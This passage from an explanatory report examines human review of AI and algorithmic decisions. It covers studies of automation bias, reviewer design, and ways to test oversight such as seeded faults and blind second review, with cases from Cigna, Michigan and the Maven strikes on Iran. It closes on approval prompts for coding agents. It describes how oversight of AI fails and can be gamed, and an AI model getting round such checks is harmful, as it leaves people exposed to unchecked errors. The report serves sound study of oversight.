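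The average conceals a large difference between two situations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both effects with the same design and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
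|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Those who struggled with hotel reviews could not tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, so they overrode more correct answers than incorrect ones.

Most of these experiments used older classification software, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the later ones, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall gain or loss. Newer evidence on generative AI shows a loss again. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

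The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The results also varied widely, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, old technology alone is unlikely to explain the 2024 result. Medical trials show the same pattern. *AI Consilium* reports that in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but no better than the AI alone. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the human reviewer performs worse than the AI.

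People do sometimes improve on a model's performance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o alone solved 71% of a set of problems, more than the average person, and that people working with it solved even more. Their final answers did not simply match the model's, so they were contributing something. But they were solving the problems jointly with a chatbot, which gave them more scope to contribute than a reviewer who can only accept or change a finished recommendation.

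### When reviewers add value

The benefits model is right 97% of the time, and few caseworkers could match that on every kind of claim. They are more likely to improve on the model in particular groups of cases, such as people who have just moved house, or when they have facts the model never received. In the Joint Research Centre's study, researchers gave the professionals and the AI the same six facts about each applicant, so the professionals had no extra facts to contribute.

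Extra information can help reviewers catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could consult the family's records, so they could form a view without the score.

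Feedback may help people learn when to rely on a system. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When participants received this feedback along with explanations of the AI's output, humans and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30, though the true effect could be zero. When they received explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who has never learned how often such explanations are wrong.

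None of those studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have another cause. Feedback would also be hard to provide in a benefits office. A caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal may hear about the error months later if the claimant appeals, and never if the claimant gives up.

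## Selecting, equipping and empowering reviewers

Hiring capable caseworkers does not by itself give the benefits office effective reviewers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- she has the power to change the outcome (causal power);
- she knows enough about the case, the system and her options (epistemic access);
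- she can choose an action and carry it through, which someone exhausted or numb with boredom may be unable to do (self-control);
- she wants to reduce the risk of harm, while giving other interests their due (fitting intentions).

The conditions come from a conceptual argument, not experiments. How much of each a reviewer needs depends on the job. The conditions are useful to a manager because none can replace another. For example, a better screen won't help a caseworker whose manager forbids overrides.

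The EDPS based its 2025 advice on these conditions, though it describes the third as the agency to override, which overlaps with the first. It sorts the remedies into organisational measures (working conditions, time, training), technical measures (explanations and screen design) and the reviewer's personal profile. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these remedies into items that an EU institution can check off. Both documents are guidance, and the evidence for individual items is uneven.

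### Power to change the outcome

Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In the benefits office, a caseworker might change a refusal to an award on her screen while the payment system still processes the refusal. The office can test for this by overriding a dummy claim and checking the resulting payment. Reviewers can also be unable to intervene because they don't know how. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a manager sees at once that software has linked a performance warning to the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct the record.

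More often, reviewers have a working override but their organisation discourages them from using it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

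Two signs that reviewers lack power are notes in which caseworkers disagree with decisions they approved, and override rates that depend on the manager rather than the kind of claim. A low override rate is a weaker sign, because the model is usually right.

The EDPS recommends writing the power to override into the reviewer's job description and making the override button easy to reach. Reviewers should also be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. There is some evidence that real choice matters, though it concerns how powerlessness feels rather than how many errors it causes. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

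### Access to the relevant facts

A manager must first decide whether to appoint people who know the subject or people who know the system. A caseworker can see that a letter in the file explains last month's unusual earnings, while an analyst is more likely to notice that the model misreads a whole class of payslips. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that judging an algorithm's output can be harder than making the decision unaided, and that one person may be unable to master both the subject and the algorithm. It suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which subject specialists decide cases alongside colleagues who understand the algorithm. For the benefits office, this probably means that caseworkers review the files, an analyst checks the totals, and they have a routine way to share what they find.

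Subject experts also need help adjusting to the new job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops were about what people wanted from the work and did not establish which approach catches more errors.

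The reviewer's screen should show the source documents and what is missing from them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an empty address field, which software might treat as suspicious although the person's address is protected. A risk score shown in red can suggest fraud before the reviewer has read anything, and a score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know what produced it or how other people scored.

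The EDPS wants systems to display their confidence, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to the model's reliability, whereas Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits as inconsistent. The scores also don't help reviewers catch errors the model makes with high confidence. A plain statement such as "no payslip for March" may be more useful to a caseworker than "87% confident", because she can act on it.

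Explanations are harder to get right than managers might expect. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that showing people the AI's written reasoning made them more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong, while highlighting within the text made no notable difference. In a 2021 study cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation changed how often people relied on the AI but not their overall accuracy, and the most persuasive type also made them slower.

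However, the EDPS cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, particularly when the task is difficult and the explanation simple. The findings may differ because an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check, and does harm when it only makes the answer sound reasonable. On that view, "monthly earnings of €1,150, from the payslip dated 3 March" is a good explanation because the caseworker can open the payslip, while a fluent paragraph about the claimant's "income pattern" is a bad one.

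Training should include real failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who met system failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. This may work better than general instruction, which did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from that bias. The EDPS also recommends teaching reviewers how the system works, how to take back control, which kind of error to watch for most closely, and what counts as a good decision when the rules leave room for judgement. In the benefits office, a trainer could use last year's successful appeals, showing reviewers the original recommendation and the document that proved it wrong.

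### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Ghanem notes that once a reviewer has seen the model's recommendation, her errors are no longer independent of the model's. The obvious remedy is to have her record a decision before she sees the recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning something that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think a problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

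*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a test with 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals and tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. The table shows the results for identifying the ingredient.

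| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them much better at resisting wrong advice, though they still did worse on those questions than people who had no advice. Their overall accuracy did not improve, so they must have done worse on questions where the AI was right. The averages imply that they answered roughly 67% of those questions correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. If those rough figures held elsewhere, forcing would improve overall accuracy only where more than about a fifth of recommendations were wrong. In the benefits office, even the riskiest tenth of claims has an error rate of only 15%.

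That is a reason to pilot the method before adopting it, not to reject it. The implied loss is small and could be due to chance, and the participants were amateurs who got most of the meals wrong when working alone. A caseworker with a complete file should have a better first answer to defend. The office may also care more about wrong refusals than about the errors that forcing adds.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so an office can choose among them partly by how much time they add. A 30-second wait would take 42% of a 72-second review but only 4% of a 12-minute one. Deciding first adds little time if the reviewer has to read the file anyway, and it leaves a record of what she thought before the model could influence her. *First Impressions* cites another option, guided reflection alongside an explanation, which reduced over-reliance and improved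 accuracy in an experiment on predicting diabetes.

Reviewers may dislike the forcing designs. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* rated them as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* warns that too much disruption can add to mental effort and make people perform worse. Still, a manager shouldn't choose a screen by asking staff which they prefer, because in the meals experiment, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

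Deciding first also gives reviewers regular practice without the system, which may slow the loss of skill. If they see only risky claims, this practice is incomplete, because they will forget what an ordinary claim looks like. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, and regularly giving people decisions to make without the algorithm. The EDPS checklist adds periodic tests of unaided decision-making. These precautions are sensible, but the Polish colonoscopy study did not test any of them.

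### Self-control

Sterz and colleagues define self-control broadly enough to include the ability to stay attentive. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the overseer lacks self-control through no fault of her own. The EDPS cites a fatal example from March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators criticised the driver's distraction, but also found that Uber's system did too little to ensure she paid attention.

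The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, rotation between tasks, no other duties during oversight, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions, but it sets no numbers. Mackworth's experiments suggest that the person watching a payment run should be replaced after about half an hour. For people who read files, the office could look at its logs. If reviewers decide faster and agree more often late in the day, with the same mix of claims, their shifts are probably too long.

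Rotation can also help keep reviewers independent, but this calls for a longer timetable. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, favours fixed terms for people in supervisory roles so that they do not come to identify with the provider or their own institution. Moving a caseworker to the telephones for an afternoon would rest her attention without making her more independent.

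### Fitting intentions

Reviewers with enough power, knowledge and energy may still approve decisions they doubt, because their employer rewards them for something other than accuracy. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran Robodebt, a scheme that compared tax data with the income claimants had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under policies and targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

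Sterz and colleagues also describe conflicts between roles. A recruiter who must invite only the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the software may look worse at the first task for doing the second. The benefits office creates the same conflict if it judges caseworkers by how quickly they clear the queue. One sign would be an approval rate that rises as each monthly deadline approaches.

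Paperwork can also push people towards approval. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if she thinks she cannot justify changing it. They offer this only as a possibility, but it is consistent with the labelling experiment in which people corrected fewer errors when corrections took more work. Requiring a short reason for every decision is better than dropping the written reason for overrides. The office keeps a useful record, and agreeing with the model takes as much effort as disagreeing.

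Rewarding overrides would be a mistake too. The EDPS lists override frequency as a figure organisations might track, but making it a target would give reviewers a reason to change correct decisions. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. How managers respond to mistakes probably matters more. The EDPS advises them to investigate why the process allowed an error instead of blaming the reviewer, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that people who expect harsh punishment may be reluctant to contradict an algorithm.

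### Redesigning the benefits office's review

Suppose the invented office replaces its 72-second, score-only reviews and has its ten reviewers divide the 6,000 riskiest claims among themselves, spending 12 minutes on each. A caseworker spends most of that time reading the documents, then records an award and a one-line reason. She sees the model's recommendation only after that. If it matches her award, she is finished. If it differs, she uses the last few minutes to check the facts behind the difference, and her final decision takes effect.

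| What changes | Before | After | Condition served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 72 seconds on every claim | 12 minutes on the riskiest tenth | Access to facts, self-control |
| Evidence | A score, in red | The full file, with missing and conflicting items listed | Access to facts |
| Order | Score first | Caseworker's decision first | Access to facts |
| Explanation | None | The facts the model used, each with a link to its source | Access to facts |
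| Overriding | One click to approve, a form to disagree | One short reason either way | Power, intentions |
| Effect of an override | Nobody has checked | Staff trace test claims through to payment | Power |
| Suspected wider fault | Caseworker mentions it to a colleague | Caseworker can halt the system without reprisal | Power, intentions |
| Workload | A target of 50 claims an hour | A maximum of 30 files a shift, with rotation | Self-control, intentions |
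| Training | A manual | Past failures, and ordinary claims decided without the model | Access to facts |

The cap of 30 files a day fits the office's capacity, since each reviewer has 600 files to read over 20 working days, or six hours of reading a day. But it leaves no slack, so each hour a reviewer spends on training or practice means five fewer files reviewed.

The EDPS also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. The office does not have time to do this for every file, but it could have a second caseworker read those where the first disagrees with the model. At the detection and false override rates assumed earlier, reviewers would change 795 of the 6,000 recommendations, 255 of them wrongly. Second readings would take 159 hours, so the office would have to cut the number of files it reviews to about 5,300. This may well be worthwhile, because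 the office would drop the files with the lowest risk of error, and the second readings could prevent many of the wrong changes. The second caseworker should decide without seeing either the model's answer or her colleague's, because otherwise she may simply side with one of them.

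## Testing whether review works

The redesigned review at the invented benefits office follows sensible advice, but its detection rate of 60% and false override rate of 5% are still assumptions. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that an agency should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

### Green's argument

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. All of them are based on the assumption that a person reviewing an individual decision can catch the algorithm's mistakes.

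Green's first premise is that people often can't oversee automated decisions effectively. An agency can get round a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve them without real review. Policies that let people override the system go further, but people tend to use that discretion badly. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but they frequently do so to detain people whom the tool would have released, and often more harshly when the defendant is Black. Green also found that none of the policies defined "meaningful" input, though California's newer rules do. The usual methods of supporting such input also work less well than hoped. Explanations, for example, can make people trust wrong answers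 more.

The next premise is that a safeguard that doesn't work is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

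Oversight also shifts blame down to the people who use the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, whom the department disciplined. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

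Green therefore wants agencies to justify both an algorithm and its planned oversight in writing before they adopt the algorithm. Agencies would test the oversight with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the officials who will do it, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. If the evidence were too weak, the agency could not use the algorithm in the decision.

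### Replies to Green

The evidence better supports the claim that people often cannot oversee automated decisions effectively than the claim that they never can. Green accepts that staff at the Allegheny County child protection hotline overrode many wrong scores, and calls the scope for improving oversight an open empirical question. The later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found gains from combining people and AI where people alone were better than the AI alone.

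Imperfect review may also be worth having. At the assumed rates, the benefits office's reviewers would miss 360 of the 900 errors in the routed queue, but the office would still make 285 fewer wrong decisions than it would without review. Green would have the office improve the algorithm or stop using it, rather than run it without review. But if an office that cannot afford 100 caseworkers stopped using the algorithm, it might keep claimants waiting for months, which would also harm them.

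Some would add that oversight serves purposes besides accuracy, such as giving people a hearing. That can justify review only where reviewers hear the people affected, and it doesn't support an assurance that "a human checks" for mistakes.

Part of Green's argument applies even if review works perfectly, because accurate oversight of an unjust system, such as mass surveillance, would make the system harder to oppose without making it just. A good test result is therefore a reason to trust the review, but it is little help in deciding whether the office should use the software for that purpose.

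It seems fair to require any office to show that review reduces harm compared with the realistic alternatives. Five measures can help, though each can mislead.

### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a known error that an office places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The benefits office could copy closed claims where experienced caseworkers agree on the right answer, give the copies new dates and attach a wrong recommendation to each. Software would block any payment or letter resulting from the copies. This would answer AESIA's objection that deliberate errors could hurt real families, while still testing reviewers under ordinary conditions.

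If the office plants 200 faults over four months and reviewers correct 120, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to judge the team. Estimates for ten individual reviewers would be far too rough to rank them, because each reviewer would see only 20 faults and have a margin of more than 20 points.

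A reviewer who changed every recommendation would catch every seeded fault, so the office must also plant correct cases. If reviewers wrongly change 10 of 200 correct cases, the measured false override rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. Even at the unfavourable end of both ranges, with 53% detection and 9% false overrides, reviewing the routed queue would remove 477 errors a month and add 459. The office could then be fairly confident that review removes more errors than it adds, but not of how many more. Reading all 400 planted cases would take 80 of the team's 4,800 hours.

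The redesigned review also records the caseworker's own answer before she sees the model's. Ghanem suggests tracking how often the two answers disagree, which is more informative when the cases include seeded faults. If reviewers first got 140 of the 200 right but finished with 120, seeing the recommendation left them with 20 fewer correct answers. They would need a better screen or procedure more than another course in benefits law.

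Seeded faults test reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An average detection rate of 60% might combine 90% on arithmetic slips with 30% on whether two claimants live as a couple, so the office should report each kind separately. A manager who wants a good score can plant obvious errors, and reviewers who recognise a planted case by its number can warn their colleagues. Ghanem advises treating such test sets as sensitive and changing them regularly. Someone outside the review team should choose the faults, in proportion to the errors that audits and appeals have found.

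### Blind second review

The blind second readings proposed for the redesigned review can also measure its accuracy if they cover a random sample of cases, not only those where the first caseworker disagrees with the model. Because the cases are real, the readings can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

After the first review, the routed queue would still contain 615 wrong decisions, about 10% of the total. A sample of 300 would include about 31 of them. If the second caseworker is no more accurate than the first, she will dispute about 18 of the 31, and also 13 or 14 decisions that were right. The resulting 32 disagreements are close to the number of errors only by coincidence, so someone more senior has to settle each one.

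The office can then correct for the errors that both readers missed. Dividing the 18 confirmed errors by the 60% detection rate gives an estimate of 30. This is probably still too low, because errors that one reader has missed tend to be harder to see. Two people who have learned the same wrong rule will also agree. The test also loses its value if a manager picks the sample or the second reader can find out what the first decided.

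### Override rate against error rate

The share of recommendations that reviewers change means little until the office knows how many recommendations were wrong. At the assumed rates, reviewers would change 13.25% of the 6,000 cases in the routed queue. A team that changes only 1% has changed 60 cases, so it can have corrected at most 60 of the 900 errors, a detection rate of 6.7%. The office can calculate this limit without planting test cases.

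A high override rate offers no such assurance, as these invented teams show:

| Reviewers of the 6,000 cases | Cases changed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 60% of errors, wrongly change 5% of correct cases | 795 | 540 | 255 | 285 fewer |
| Change the same number of cases at random | 795 | 119 | 676 | 557 more |
| Change 1% of cases, always correctly | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 fewer |

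The office must judge the review team against the queue's 15% error rate, not the model's overall rate of 3%. Otherwise a team that changes only 3% of the cases it reviews would seem to be doing its job.

Override rates are also easy to manipulate. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the software is really making the decisions. An organisation could respond by asking staff to disagree more often, even when they find nothing wrong.

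### Time per case and time to stop

Review times are most useful for showing that reviews were too short to be careful. If a careful review takes 12 minutes and the median is 90 seconds, most reviewers cannot have read the file properly. Long times are weaker evidence that a review was careful, because a caseworker may leave a file open over lunch. Averages can also mislead, since 23 minutes on half the files and one minute on the rest still comes to 12. If managers reward speed or slowness, staff will change how long they take to match.

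The office should also run drills to time its emergency stop, as Ghanem recommends. A stop that takes a supervisor 20 minutes can't halt a payment run that finishes in 15.

### Outcomes on appeal

Appeals bring in a fresh decision-maker and often new facts, but they reveal little about people who never appeal. An office can also improve its appeal figures without improving its decisions, by making appeals harder or by conceding strong cases before a hearing. Successful appeals are less useful as a measure of review than as a source of realistic errors to plant in cases, to test whether reviewers catch them.

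### Testing compliance with the law

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests as ways to assess compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules. A checklist might ask whether overseers have been told about automation bias, whether they have been trained and whether the system has a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

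Checklists take few resources, but an organisation can pass one without reducing any risk. Empirical tests need people who know how to run them, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after the software or the staff change. In a position paper, Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, perhaps by running an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer, but they did not try the combination.

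That trigger may be too weak. An office whose reviewers have certificates and a working override button would get a clear result from the checklist, even if they changed only 1% of decisions in a queue where 15% were wrong. A large gap between the override rate and the error rate would be a better reason to test. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias might eventually require something similar.

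Some questions have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give fairness as an example, because its definitions conflict. The benefits office can plant faults only where its experts agree, which leaves its hardest cases untested. Langer and colleagues also warn that an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The office could guard against this by writing down, before launch, which results would make it change the arrangement.

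### Cigna's bulk denials

Review time is the most revealing measure in the Cigna case. The company's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials. ProPublica reported that software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it, and that doctors signed denials for the mismatches in batches. The doctors also received monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

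If this account is right, someone could have put a claim for a clearly justified medical test into a batch as a seeded fault, and a doctor who never opened the file would have had no way to notice it. This doesn't mean that most denials were wrong. That depends on how good the list was, and ProPublica reports neither its error rate nor how often doctors overruled it.

Appeals also provide little evidence of whether review works, because few patients file them. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal, which would have left about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unexamined. According to a complaint quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

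The result of an appeal can also depend on who hears it. One patient's doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary. In statistics on internal appeals, the original refusal would have counted as correct.

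Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that its reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. The company called the reporting "misleading and inflammatory" in court and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. A federal court allowed a class action to go ahead in March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). That decision did not settle whether the process was lawful.

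### Michigan's fraud findings

An after-the-fact review of Michigan's MiDAS system produced an estimate of how many decisions were wrong, which Cigna's critics don't have for Cigna. In the final review of findings that nobody had appealed, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reversed about 70% overall. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the usual figure of 93% came from a review of only some of the cases.

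Appeals would have produced a different estimate of how often the fraud findings were wrong. In 2015 the agency took thousands of cases back from the state's hearing system. Staff had by then reviewed 7,328 of them and confirmed fraud in 582, or 8%, according to FOX 17 (2015). Fraud was thus confirmed even less often in the contested cases than in the rest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given proper notice, so many people could not appeal in time.

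The reasons for the reversals show why human involvement helped so little. Partway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement in the original decision, and had reversed 6,872 of them. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of these reversals to its practice of spreading a person's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would seem to have been working while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

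An investigator who followed the agency's method faithfully would have confirmed those findings, and so would a blind second reader with the same training. A seeded-fault test based on the same method would have scored both as correct. Only someone able to question the method could have found the mistake. This supports Green's view that many errors begin with decisions made well above the reviewer.

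Another 15% of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that calling the claimant would sometimes have helped more than reviewing the file again. The files may also have been incomplete. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data import fault that often left the system without the information it needed.

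Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told its critics in 2016 that trained staff had investigated and decided every fraud case since August 2015, contacting claimants or employers where necessary. This was an improvement on a computer acting alone, but adding staff was not enough, since the agency later reversed 44% of the earlier findings that had gone to an investigator. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes claimants who had lost homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime.

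### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The American military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing operations, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US officials said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

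A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds at most. That rate is for the whole operation and doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target. If 100 people had worked in parallel around the clock, they could have spent 2.4 person-hours on each target, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war. An outsider would need the number of reviewers and their logs to know the review time.

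The other measures are no easier to apply. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. If the 2026 version made nearly as many mistakes, a low rejection rate would be alarming. But those figures are old, and identifying an object is a different task from recommending a target. The military does not appear to have published either a current error rate or the number of recommendations that people rejected.

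An organization may not have the records to test whether human review works. A military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare those strikes with the rest.

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Accounts of the cause differ:

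- Two sources told Reuters (2026) that officials appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence.
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, points to an analyst's note that others missed and to systems that did not share data.
- Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, citing Bloomberg, describes a series of preventable failures that included relying too much on AI.

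All three could be true, and they call for different tests. If reviewers trusted a recommendation that the file contradicted, seeded faults could have exposed this. If the file was out of date, a careful reviewer with plenty of time might still have approved the strike, and so might a blind second reviewer who used the same database. To detect this problem, testers would have had to plant stale records and see whether anyone checked them against another source.

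The Pentagon said in March that the incident was under investigation, and it has not published its findings. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if he is right, that would not show how well the person checked. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do, and that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

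US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automated check might well catch an outdated record, as long as it uses different data from the system it is checking.

### British recruiters

Some organisations never measure their reviewers' performance because they misjudge whether anyone is reviewing at all. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, in *Recruitment rewired* (2026), was that many employers who automate recruitment are probably letting software make significant decisions alone. Inside Privacy notes that many had described their tools as supporting human decisions. Human involvement was especially slight in shortlisting, according to Blake Morgan's *When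 the computer says no*.

The employers volunteered to take part, and the ICO stresses that its work was neither an audit nor an investigation. The findings therefore cannot show how common the problem is among British employers or how many good candidates the software rejected.

Employers would struggle to tell from their own records whether review works. A company never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. It would be more practical to seed a fault by submitting an invented application that meets every stated requirement, giving it a low score and seeing whether a recruiter overrides it. If recruiters read only applications above a cut-off score, they will miss the application however carefully they read.

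## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

An approval prompt is an AI agent's request for a person's permission to take one particular action. The agent describes the action on screen and waits for the person to allow or refuse it. In the invented benefits office, the emergency-payment agent might stop before sending €150 and show a caseworker the amount, the account number, and buttons to allow or refuse the payment.

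Most of the evidence on approval prompts comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call the prompt the simplest and most common safeguard for agents. A developer who adds one doesn't have to predict everything the agent might try. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes two alternatives and their drawbacks in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A sandbox isolates the agent so that it can do little damage, but users must configure it for each new capability. Users can also turn the prompts off, but that removes the protection.

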